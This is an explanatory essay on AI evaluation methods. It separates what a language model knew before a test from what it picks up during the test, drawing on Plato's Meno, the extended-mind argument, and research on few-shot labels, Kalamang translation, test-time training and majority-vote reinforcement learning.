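# How learning during a test undermines claims about what an AI model already knew

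## What a test of existing knowledge assumes

People usually test what a language model knows by asking it questions and grading the answers. Readers tend to treat the score as a measure of what the model knew before the test, which assumes that the model learned nothing during it. This assumption often fails for current models because they can learn from material they encounter during a test, such as worked examples, documents, search results, and corrections to earlier answers.

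The same dispute appears in Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue of about 385 BCE, in which Socrates argues that what people call learning is really recollection. To prove it, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has had no lessons in geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and so an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says four feet, and Socrates leads him to see that this would give sixteen square feet. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and then gives up. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square. He asks whether each diagonal cuts its square in half, which it does. The boy counts the halves inside the tilted square, gets an area of eight square feet, and identifies the diagonal as the side.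 "Were not all these answers given out of his own head?" Socrates asks, and Meno agrees that they were.

A critic can reply that Socrates taught the boy, since Socrates drew the diagonal after the boy had run out of ideas. The critic is denying one of the premises listed in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, that nobody told the boy what to say along the way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*, Socrates asks leading questions and eventually shows the boy the answer in the form of a question, but he also gets the boy to work out why it follows from things the boy already believed. Vlastos (1965), in *Anamnesis in the Meno*, adds that the boy finishes with a true belief and not yet with knowledge.

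The boy could have reached the right answer either because he already knew the solution or because he learned it during the questioning. But before the diagonal appeared he said four feet and then three, so he did not yet have the solution in a form he could give when asked. People who test AI models have to choose between the same two descriptions. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has. *Teaching* means giving it an ability or fact it did not have, whether or not the tester meant to.

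### Testing a language model

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers that control this computation are called the model's *weights*, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of text well. They don't change in ordinary use, and they contain everything the model has kept from its training. *Fine-tuning* changes them by training the model further on a smaller set of data.

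The *prompt* is the text the model receives on a particular occasion. It contains the question and may also contain instructions, documents or worked examples. *Tools* are outside programs the model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and their output goes back into the prompt. Researchers call it *in-context learning* when material in the prompt changes a model's answers while the weights stay the same.

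A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The tester sends each question to the model and compares the reply with a reference answer, often using a second model as the judge. In a *closed-book test*, the model gets only the question, without documents, tools, worked examples or memory of other questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduced *ElephantBench*, a closed-book benchmark of questions about obscure facts on which sources give differing accounts. A reply counts as complete only if it contains every verified account and no wrong one. A model's *stored knowledge* is what it can produce under closed-book conditions from its weights as they stood when the test began. *Test-supplied information* is anything relevant to the answer that reaches the model during the test.

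Many tests are not closed-book, and for good reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) points out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a prompt which suits a model badly shows little about what the model could do with a better one. It therefore recommends experiments in elicitation, which it defines as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities" after training. This definition covers both drawing out abilities the model already has and adding to them. The Network also tells testers to tune their prompts on different questions from the ones they report. That stops them from fitting the prompt to particular questions, but it doesn't rule out a prompt that teaches the subject as a whole.

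### Three claims that rest on one score

Suppose a model scores 70% on a biology exam with some reference material in the prompt. One reader concludes that the model has stored 70% of the subject, another that it can answer 70% of such questions with this kind of help, and a third that it could answer most of the rest with a bit more material or training. These claims are about stored knowledge, assisted performance, and how much the model can learn from a given amount of material or training, and they need different evidence.

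A claim that a model already knew something needs a closed-book test. Even then, a single pass or failure is weak evidence of what the model knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues this from the distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance. A model may fail because it cannot reply in the required format, much as a child may fail because she misunderstood the wording.

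A claim about a model's assisted performance must specify what help the model received. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) makes this point about systems that answer from retrieved documents, where the quality of the answers cannot be separated from the quality of the retrieval. It recommends holding the retrieval fixed while swapping one model for another. A single score also doesn't show how much help a model needs to learn something, so testers need a learning curve, with scores at several amounts of help.

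### One equation with two unknowns

A simple model of a score makes the trouble exact. Let *k* be the share of the questions whose answers the model knew beforehand, *a* the share of the remaining questions that it picks up during the test, and *g* its chance of guessing right when it has neither. The expected score is then

S = k + (1 − k)a + (1 − k)(1 − a)g

On multiple-choice questions with four options, *g* is 0.25. Take model A, which knew 60% of the answers and picks up nothing, and model B, which knew 20% and picks up half of the rest. Model A scores 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. Model B scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.70. If the tester takes the supporting material away, *a* drops to zero for both, and the tie breaks:

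| | Known beforehand (*k*) | Picked up (*a*) | Score with material | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 70% | 40% |

The equation is equivalent to 1 − S = (1 − k)(1 − a)(1 − g), so swapping the values of *k* and *a* doesn't change the score. With *g* at 0.25, every pair for which (1 − k)(1 − a) equals 0.4 gives 70%, including the pair for a model that knew nothing beforehand and learned 60% of the answers during the test. Adding questions would make the 70% more precise, but it wouldn't separate what the model already knew from what it learned.

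Testing the model without the material as well makes it possible to calculate k and a separately. If S₀ is the score without the material, then k = (S₀ − g)/(1 − g) and a = (S − S₀)/(1 − S₀). For model B, these formulas give the correct values, k = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2 and a = (0.70 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.5.

Xia (2026) reaches the same conclusion for document-reading systems in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. In Xia's example, two systems both score 0.60 with evidence in the prompt, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. Xia also tests the model with only the relevant passages, then measures what fraction of the gain from those passages a system achieves with a full document or search results. If the isolated passages led to a perfect score, this fraction would equal *a*. They often don't, so Xia measures that score too.

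### How well the model fits real tests

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, ran the two conditions on small models whose entire training text is public, so they could check which questions had answers in it. One model with 1.9 billion weights answered reading questions about Wikipedia passages. When the training text held the answer, the model got 11.4% right closed-book and 67.2% with the passage, compared with 1.5% and 55.4% when it did not. The 1.5% suggests that a model very rarely gets a closed-book question with a free answer right by luck, so *g* can be set to zero.

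These figures give an *a* of about 0.63 for the questions with answers in the training text and 0.55 for the others. So *a* depends partly on the questions as well as the model. This model made somewhat better use of a passage when the answer was in its training text, although those questions may also just be easier. Extra text can also lower a score. When Gu and colleagues gave a model of the same size only an irrelevant passage, its score on a set of Google search queries fell from 22.6% to 19.4%, which would make *a* slightly negative.

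The other weak spot is *k*. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for facts that a model has in its weights but fails to produce when asked. They gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The standard for recall was strict, since a model had to answer four versions of the question correctly, two of them reversed (from "where did this band first play?" to "which band first played there?"). When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

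A closed-book score is therefore a lower bound on what is in the weights, and that bound depends on how the tester asks and how long the model may think. A passage in the prompt may supply a fact the model never had, or it may help the model recall one already in its weights. The difference between the scores with and without the passage, *a*, includes both effects and cannot separate them. There are formal tests for whether a piece of information is in the weights, but this subtraction is not one of them. It does show how much of the score depended on the material, which is enough for many purposes.

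Very low values of *k* occur in practice. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text to hold as few facts as possible and to answer from the text they are given. The largest scored 3.8% on a set of closed-book factual questions, against 40.3% for a counterpart trained on the same kind of text without anonymisation.

### When the difference matters

The difference between testing a model with and without reference material matters most for claims that the model *lacks* some knowledge. A developer may want to assure a regulator that a model doesn't know how to make a dangerous pathogen. A low closed-book score supports the claim that the model will not readily give the recipe to someone who only asks for it. But the score is weak evidence of what the model would do for someone who pastes in a textbook, which depends on *a*. Conversely, a tester who reports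 only a score with reference material may attribute to the weights knowledge that came from the material.

Comparisons between models go wrong in a similar way. Models A and B both score 70% on the test, but a buyer who needs a model to run without documents would be choosing between one that scores 70% and one that scores 40%.

The ranking can even reverse in forecasts. Suppose someone wants to predict how the two models will do on questions about events after their training, with news reports in the prompt. Neither model has any of the answers stored, so *k* is zero for both. If *a* carries over from the earlier test, model A falls to 25%, the rate for pure guessing, and model B gets 62.5%. That assumption is very doubtful given what Gu and colleagues found, but someone with only the two scores of 70% would have no reason to expect a gap.

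A user who will always have search needs to know the model's score with search, measured using a search tool that resembles their own. How much of that score came from the model's weights matters mainly to engineers.

### Whether the notebook counts as knowledge

Some philosophers would object to taking the material away. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks the address up in a notebook he carries everywhere. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her, and it doesn't matter whether the information is inside the skull. Taking away the notebook would make Otto less competent, just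 as removing part of his brain would. By this reasoning, giving a closed-book test to a model that always works with a search engine is like testing Otto without his notebook.

The argument is good, but it applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. Clark and Chalmers list the features that make Otto's notebook count as holding his beliefs: he rarely acts without consulting it, it is easy to get at, he trusts it automatically, and he endorsed the entries when he wrote them (they are less sure that the last is required). They think the internet is likely to fail several of these. They also say they would be much less inclined to credit Otto with a standing belief if he consulted a guidebook only once. A passage that a tester puts into the prompt for a single question is much more like the guidebook. A file of notes that a model keeps and consults in all its work is closer to Otto's notebook,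 and the objection is strong in that case.

A test can be run without first settling what knowledge is. Clark and Chalmers allow that the brain's portable resources are of interest in their own right, and that in borderline cases what counts as knowledge may depend on the standards in use when someone asks. For a test, those standards come from the claim it is meant to certify. If a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the download doesn't include the company's search engine, so a claim about what the download contains should cover only the weights. If the company sells an assistant with search and a permanent memory, customers use the whole system, so the claim should cover all of it. The same model can then know a fact under one claim and lack it under the other without contradiction, provided the report of the score states which parts of the system the claim covers.

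Systems that never stop learning raise a further difficulty, because stored knowledge was defined by when the test began. *Nested Learning* (2025) argues that a model that learns continually has no separate training time and test time. A tester can still save a copy of such a system at a chosen moment, test the copy, and include the date it was saved in any claim about what the system knew.

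## Examples in the prompt: recognising a known task or learning a new one

A saved copy of a model has fixed weights, but its answers can still improve during a test if the prompt contains worked examples. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. In *zero-shot* prompting, the tester gives the model a review and asks for a verdict. In *few-shot* prompting, the tester first shows several other reviews, each followed by an answer, "positive" or "negative", called its *label*, and then gives the new review without a label.

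Examples usually raise the score, and they can do so in two ways. A model trained on millions of reviews may be able to judge their tone, but a review on its own doesn't show whether the task is to judge the text, continue it or summarise it. *Task recognition* is using the examples to identify which already known task the tester wants. *Task learning* is using them to acquire a rule or mapping that the model did not have before, such as a company's private scheme for sorting complaints into types A, B and C. Recognition is a form of elicitation and task learning is a result of teaching, but subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score measures only their combined effect. To separate them, researchers change the labels in the examples.

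### Random and reversed labels

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong labels should stop it from learning the task correctly. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six models, the largest of them OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, using 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions and 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions, although its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

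Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores mostly fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the possible labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label from the text in the usual way. So this was task recognition, in which the examples helped largely by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible, and the rest came from the models' weights.

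Reversed labels contradict what a model already knows, rather than just removing information as random labels do. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", but scored answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual score, and one that followed them would fall far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% that a perfect reversal would give. Small models' scores hardly changed, and GPT-3's fell only to about the level of guessing.

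Fine-tuning mattered as well as size. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but versions that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions never dropped clearly below guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that this fine-tuning made the models rely more on the usual meanings of labels, while also making them better at learning unfamiliar labels.

The question remains open for small models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that examples alone cannot override the meanings small models attach to familiar label words. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion weights gained from reversed examples on some tasks. The two results may be compatible, because a model can gain from the examples without reversing most of its answers. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners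 for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed the answers to a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point. Examples in the prompt worked badly, and fine-tuning worked much better.

### Separating recognition from learning

Reversed labels set stored knowledge against the examples, so a failure could mean that the model learned nothing or that its old habits won. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, added a condition in which the labels have no useful meaning of their own:

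| Condition | Label after a favourable review | What the examples allow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", consistent within the prompt | Learning |

The abstract prompts also left out any description of the task. Because models tended to link "0" with negative, Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned the digits for every test question. A favourable review might be "0" in one prompt and "1" in the next, so a model could do well only by learning the assignment from the examples.

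The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and models from three families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat with larger models and with more examples in the prompt. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, recognised tasks well enough to beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples.

With abstract labels, by contrast, small models did about equally badly however many examples they got, while large models improved steeply with more examples. With 32 examples, the largest models scored much higher than they did with random labels. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models (OPT is Meta's family of open models) needed only 16 examples to match the scores they got with correct labels. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

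These results also help explain why random labels seemed harmless in 2022. Most of the experiments that year used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples. In larger models with more examples, the gap between correct and random labels widened because those models had begun to use the pairing of texts and labels.

The abstract condition shows that a model learned something from the prompt, but it may be very little. With two classes there are only two ways to assign the symbols, so a model that can already tell praise from complaint needs one bit of information from the examples. With six classes there are 720 ways, but identifying the right one still takes less than 10 bits. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be linking the symbols to concepts from their training, which would make this apparent learning an advanced kind of recognition. Success with abstract labels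 is good evidence that a model learned new names during the test, but much weaker evidence that it learned the categories.

### Examples as evidence about which task is meant

A Bayesian account of in-context learning explains how a model's answers can change so quickly while its weights stay fixed. On this account, the model learns a set of tasks in training, some more probable than others, and the examples are evidence about which one the prompt requires. Each example multiplies the odds of one task over another by the ratio of the example's probability under the first task to its probability under the second.

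Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.99 to labels having their normal meaning and 0.01 to their being reversed, and a probability of 0.1 to any given label being a mistake. A reversed label on a review then has a probability of 0.9 under the "reversed" task and 0.1 under the "normal" one, so each such example multiplies the odds on "reversed" by 9.

| Reversed examples seen | Odds on "reversed" | Probability of "reversed" |
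|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 99% |

Three examples are enough to reverse the model's answers, although it has learned no new rule. It could do both tasks from the start, and the examples only shifted probability from one to the other. A fast switch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned a new task. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets the reversed-label experiments this way, as consistent with Bayesian updating.

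The same arithmetic suggests why random labels do little damage, since the examples that favour "reversed" tend to cancel those that favour "normal". But its numbers fit real models poorly. Among 16 random labels, ten or more will be reversed about 23% of the time, and a ten-to-six split already gives odds of about 66 to 1 on "reversed". A model that updated like this would lose far more than the few points Min and colleagues measured. The small models that ignored 32 reversed examples in a row fit even less well. Real models may give reversal a much lower starting probability, update less on each label, or allow for the labels being meaningless.

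The two-task example also leaves no room for learning, because its tasks never change. Lin and Lee (2024) add learning in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. They analyse an ideal predictor trained on many small problems, in each of which the answer is a linear function of the input. The problems come in groups with similar functions. New examples change the probability of each group and move its centre towards the function that the examples follow. Lin and Lee call this task retrieval, their name for recognition, when the change in probabilities dominates, and task learning when the movement of the centres dominates.

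In the simplest case there is one input, scaled so that its square averages 1. If a group's centre has slope *w₀* and the examples follow slope *w\**, then after *k* examples the centre has moved to

w = (w₀ + kδw\*) / (1 + kδ)

Here δ is the variance of the slopes within the group divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. If δ is 0.01, ten examples move the centre only 9% of the way to the new slope, and it takes 100 to move it halfway. But each example multiplies the odds between groups, so a handful can change those odds completely. Recognition therefore tends to dominate in short prompts and learning in long ones.

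A few examples can therefore be worse than none if they point to the wrong known task. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of an apple, followed by its Korean translation, and then a similar question about a banana. The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. Lin and Lee also cite a test that asks for the last word of a passage, on which GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

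Another consequence is that misleading labels should help at first, then hurt as the number of examples grows. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 example sums that followed an altered rule for addition. Measured against ordinary addition, its error rate fell from 75% with no examples to 34% with two, because GPT-4 could tell from the examples that the task was arithmetic. The error rate then rose to 85% with 16 examples, as GPT-4 began to follow the altered rule. Random labels also began to hurt performance once Lin and Lee used more examples than the earlier experiments had.

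### How the two abilities develop in training

A few-shot score can stay level from one version of a model to the next while recognition and learning both change. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested several open models, using 16 copies of each saved at intervals during training. They used random labels to measure recognition and symbols to measure learning. From one copy to the next, one ability often rose while the other fell, in some models more than half the time.

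Wang and colleagues measured the strength of this competition by dividing the loss in one ability by the gain in the other. Models with stronger average competition ended training with lower few-shot scores, with a correlation of −0.714 across about ten models. However, larger models generally had both weaker competition and better scores, so competition may partly reflect small model size rather than cause poor performance.

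All of these experiments use a model's answers to infer what it did with its examples. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks more directly at which part of the prompt controls the answer. Its prompts define endings for invented words, and the endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot have learned the answer in training. One prompt defines "-or" as big, "-um" as one and "-nak" as many, gives the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". A model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

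Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not reliably predict the result. Pythia-12B, an older open model with 12 billion weights, copied, while Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Yang and colleagues then blocked models' access to certain words in the prompt while they were answering. Blocking the ending in the closest example had the larger effect on models that copied, while blocking the word "many" in the request had the larger effect on models that applied the definitions.

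Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model, through its training. At some point between 336 and 630 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of training text, the model's output began to depend on the requested word rather than the closest example. But the model did no better than chance at picking the right answer from four until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it needed about 3.6 trillion to write the answer without a list of options. A failing few-shot score therefore doesn't show that a model ignored the instructions or examples, because the model may have been using the right part of the prompt without yet being able to produce the answer.

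Training can directly improve a model's ability to learn from its prompt. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on exercises that define terms and then use them, it became more accurate on other datasets with invented or swapped labels. So two models with the same stored knowledge can get different few-shot scores because one has had more practice at learning from prompts.

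### Learning a language from one book

A model that already knows two categories needs only one bit of information to learn which label goes with which. Learning a language means learning thousands of words and the rules for combining them, so it is a much better test of whether a model can learn something new from its prompt. Tanzer and colleagues created such a test in 2023, *Machine Translation from One Book*, using Kalamang, a Papuan language with virtually no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model gets a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with their translations, and then has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

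The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, report that Tanzer and colleagues' system scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 57.0 for a human linguist who did the same task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later scored 59.1 with the whole book in its prompt. In Shaw and colleagues' own test, GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 without any materials. Most of the performance with the book therefore came from information supplied during the test.

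It was less clear which information did the work. A grammar book contains explanations, but it also contains many example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the results with chrF++, a version of the measure that also takes account of word order:

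| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences and word pairs from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book when translating into English, but the whole book led by 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute that lead to the book's vocabulary rather than its explanations. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and the whole book did about as well as its vocabulary predicted. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when they added word-by-word glosses to the example sentences. The best way to use the book's examples was to retrieve five for each word in the sentence being translated, which scored 38.9 into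 Kalamang with prompts less than a hundredth as long as the book.

Scores for translation into Kalamang are a better guide to what a model learned than scores for translation into English. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out that a model translating into a familiar language can use its knowledge of that language to build a sensible sentence from the meanings of the words. A reasonable translation into English may therefore depend more on the model's knowledge of English than on anything it has learned about the other language.

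Models may still be able to use grammar. When Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell genuine Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it scored up to 3 points higher with a compact list of grammatical features and the book's examples than with the examples alone. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) gives an example from Manchu, a language of northeast China. With a short grammar excerpt, the model translated a phrase as "go to the water". With a longer excerpt explaining that the phrase's case marker can indicate a means of travel, it correctly changed the translation to "go by water". The explanation clearly helped, though this is only one phrase.

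Later replications mostly support Aycock and colleagues. Shaw and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 56.7 when translating into Kalamang with sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with sentence pairs and the grammar, a difference well within the margin of error. They then tested Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in central Africa but little digital text. They digitised a printed grammar from 1981, so GPT-4.1 could not have trained on it in that form. On one set of everyday sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 without materials and 19.2 with a dictionary and the book's example sentences. Adding the book's explanations lowered the score to 17.7. A human linguist with no significant prior knowledge of Kanuri scored 19.3 using the book and dictionary.

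The Kalamang test sentences are short and easy. On more complex sentences in Kanuri, the same method raised GPT-4.1's score only a few points above its score without materials, and native speakers seldom found its Kanuri as natural as a native translation. A model may learn enough from a book to translate sentences like the ones in it while remaining far from a working command of the language.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried to improve how well a model learns from its prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to translate other languages using reference material in the prompt, rewarding it for better translations, and kept Kalamang out of the training. Its chrF score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6 with the material, but only from 14.7 to 16.9 without it. Since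 the training included no Kalamang, it had mainly improved the model's use of reference material. When they repeated the training and testing with one kind of material missing, this score fell by 8.4 points without the dictionary, 7.3 without the sentence pairs and 1.5 without the grammar passages.

One of their test sentences means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". With the material, the trained model translated it as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold". Without it, the model produced "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which is fluent English but gets only the name right.

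Human test scores have the same problem. Aycock and colleagues criticise the human score on the original Kalamang test because the test-taker may have learned from the examples during the test.

### Controls for a few-shot test

A zero-shot score can understate stored ability, because a model may fail to recognise the task or the expected form of answer. A few-shot score can overstate it, because the examples may have taught the model part of what the test measures. Testers can narrow the gap by running the same questions under several conditions:

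| Condition | What a higher score than zero-shot suggests |
|---|---|
| Instructions that state the task, the possible answers and the format | The model had the ability but needed a clearer request |
| Examples with random labels | The examples helped the model recognise a known task |
| Examples with correct labels | Recognition, learning or both |
| Examples with abstract labels, redrawn for each question | The model learned an assignment from the prompt |

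Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 68% with random labels and 80% with correct ones. At least 18 points of the gain don't depend on correct labels, so the tester can credit them to recognition. The remaining 12 points depend on the pairing of texts and labels. The tester shouldn't count all 12 as learning, because random labels can lower the score of a model that learns well from examples. A useful check is to give the model clear instructions without examples, so that there are no false labels for it to pick up. If the score also reaches 80% this way, the model didn't need to learn from examples.

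Random labels are less useful on a test of facts, where each question has its own answer. A tester can instead use examples in the same format from another subject, such as history questions before a biology exam. If these help as much as biology examples do, the gain came from the format. If only biology examples help, they may have taught the model some biology or just shown it what the subject was, so the tester would need to check whether they contain information relevant to the answers.

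A model that recognised a known task would improve within two or three examples and then level off, but a model can also learn a simple assignment of labels that fast. Steady improvement over dozens of examples is better evidence of learning, especially with abstract labels.

A tester who wants to show that a model lacks an ability should include examples. If the model then succeeds, the controls help show whether the ability was already there. The score with clear instructions and no examples is safer evidence for a claim about what the model had stored. With long reference material, the tester can vary the amount, as *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a Chinese company's model, does for Kalamang. It reports results with no book, half the book and the full book, and the gain from each amount.

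## Changing weights or notes while the test is running

Examples in a prompt affect a model's answers only while they stay in the prompt, but some systems change in ways that last longer. In *test-time training*, a program updates the model's weights during the test, using the test questions or material that comes with them. Other systems leave the weights unchanged but keep notes, which the model rereads when answering later questions. Either way, the system may have changed by the time it answers the last question.

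### Training on a puzzle's own examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and a single unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to slide every block to the left. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to between one and three new grids. A grid can have up to 900 cells in ten colours, and an answer with one wrong cell counts as wrong, although the solver gets two attempts.

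Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained language models on each puzzle just before they answered it. A puzzle with four pairs goes through these steps:

1. The program hides the second grid of one pair and turns that pair into a practice question, with the other three pairs as its examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives four practice puzzles with known answers.
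2. It makes more practice puzzles by rotating or flipping all the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. It trains the model on the practice puzzles for a small number of steps. The original weights stay fixed, and only a small added set of weights, called an *adapter*, changes.
4. The model answers the real question in several rotated and flipped versions. The program turns the answers back and submits the two most common ones.
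5. The program sets the adapter aside, and the next puzzle starts again from the original weights.

On 80 puzzles, this raised the score of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from 5% to 29%. Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on artificial puzzles of the same kind. Leaving out the rotated and recoloured copies cut the score by more than half. On the full public set of 400 puzzles, the score of a model with 8 billion weights rose from 18.3% to 47.1%.

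That second gain includes the voting in step 4. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) measured the two effects separately for a similar system on ARC's private puzzles. Voting over transformed copies multiplied accuracy by 2.6, and test-time training by a further 3. The absolute scores are now out of date, and Akyürek and colleagues' own comparison already lists 82.8% for OpenAI's o3.

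This process used no answers to test questions. The extra score came from training on the examples, which every solver gets and which the model already had in its prompt. So 47.1% is a fair score for the model combined with its training program, while 18.3% is the model's score when it only reads the examples. The two kinds of score can rank models differently. Larger models did better before the updates, but afterwards the versions with 1 and 3 billion weights scored the same. The amount of training matters too, as *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) concludes from a controlled study of two later systems. A score should therefore come with the amount of training done during the test.

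Because each puzzle gets its own adapter, nothing the model learns from one puzzle carries over to the next. When Akyürek and colleagues tried one adapter for all the puzzles, the ARC score fell by about a quarter. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, the shared adapter did better than separate ones. For instance, practice on logic puzzles with five objects helped with the three-object version. But with a shared adapter, the score on the three-object puzzles depends on whether the test also includes the five-object ones.

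### Majority voting as a reward

Most exam questions, unlike ARC puzzles, come without worked examples. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a way to train on such questions without being given the answers. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The program normally needs the correct answer, but in test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, it uses the model's most common answer instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and the program gives a reward of 1 to the answers that match the most common one and 0 to the rest. The process then repeats with the updated model, ten times over for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 80 times over for the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest.

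This training uses no correct answers, yet math scores rose steeply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open mathematics model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result was close to the model's score when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test with the correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, perhaps because a model cannot learn a fact it lacks from agreement among its own answers.

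Part of the gain comes from making the model reliably give answers it could already produce. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time. The vote picks the right answer, and training pushes the 40% towards 100%. But *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the same process can reinforce a popular wrong answer, which earns the reward and then wins a larger share of each later vote. The result depends on how closely an answer's popularity tracks its correctness. When *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem, the frequent answers were mostly right and the rare ones mostly wrong, but those in between could be either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement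 Learning* (2026) reports that there is still no formal account of when such self-made labels are reliable.

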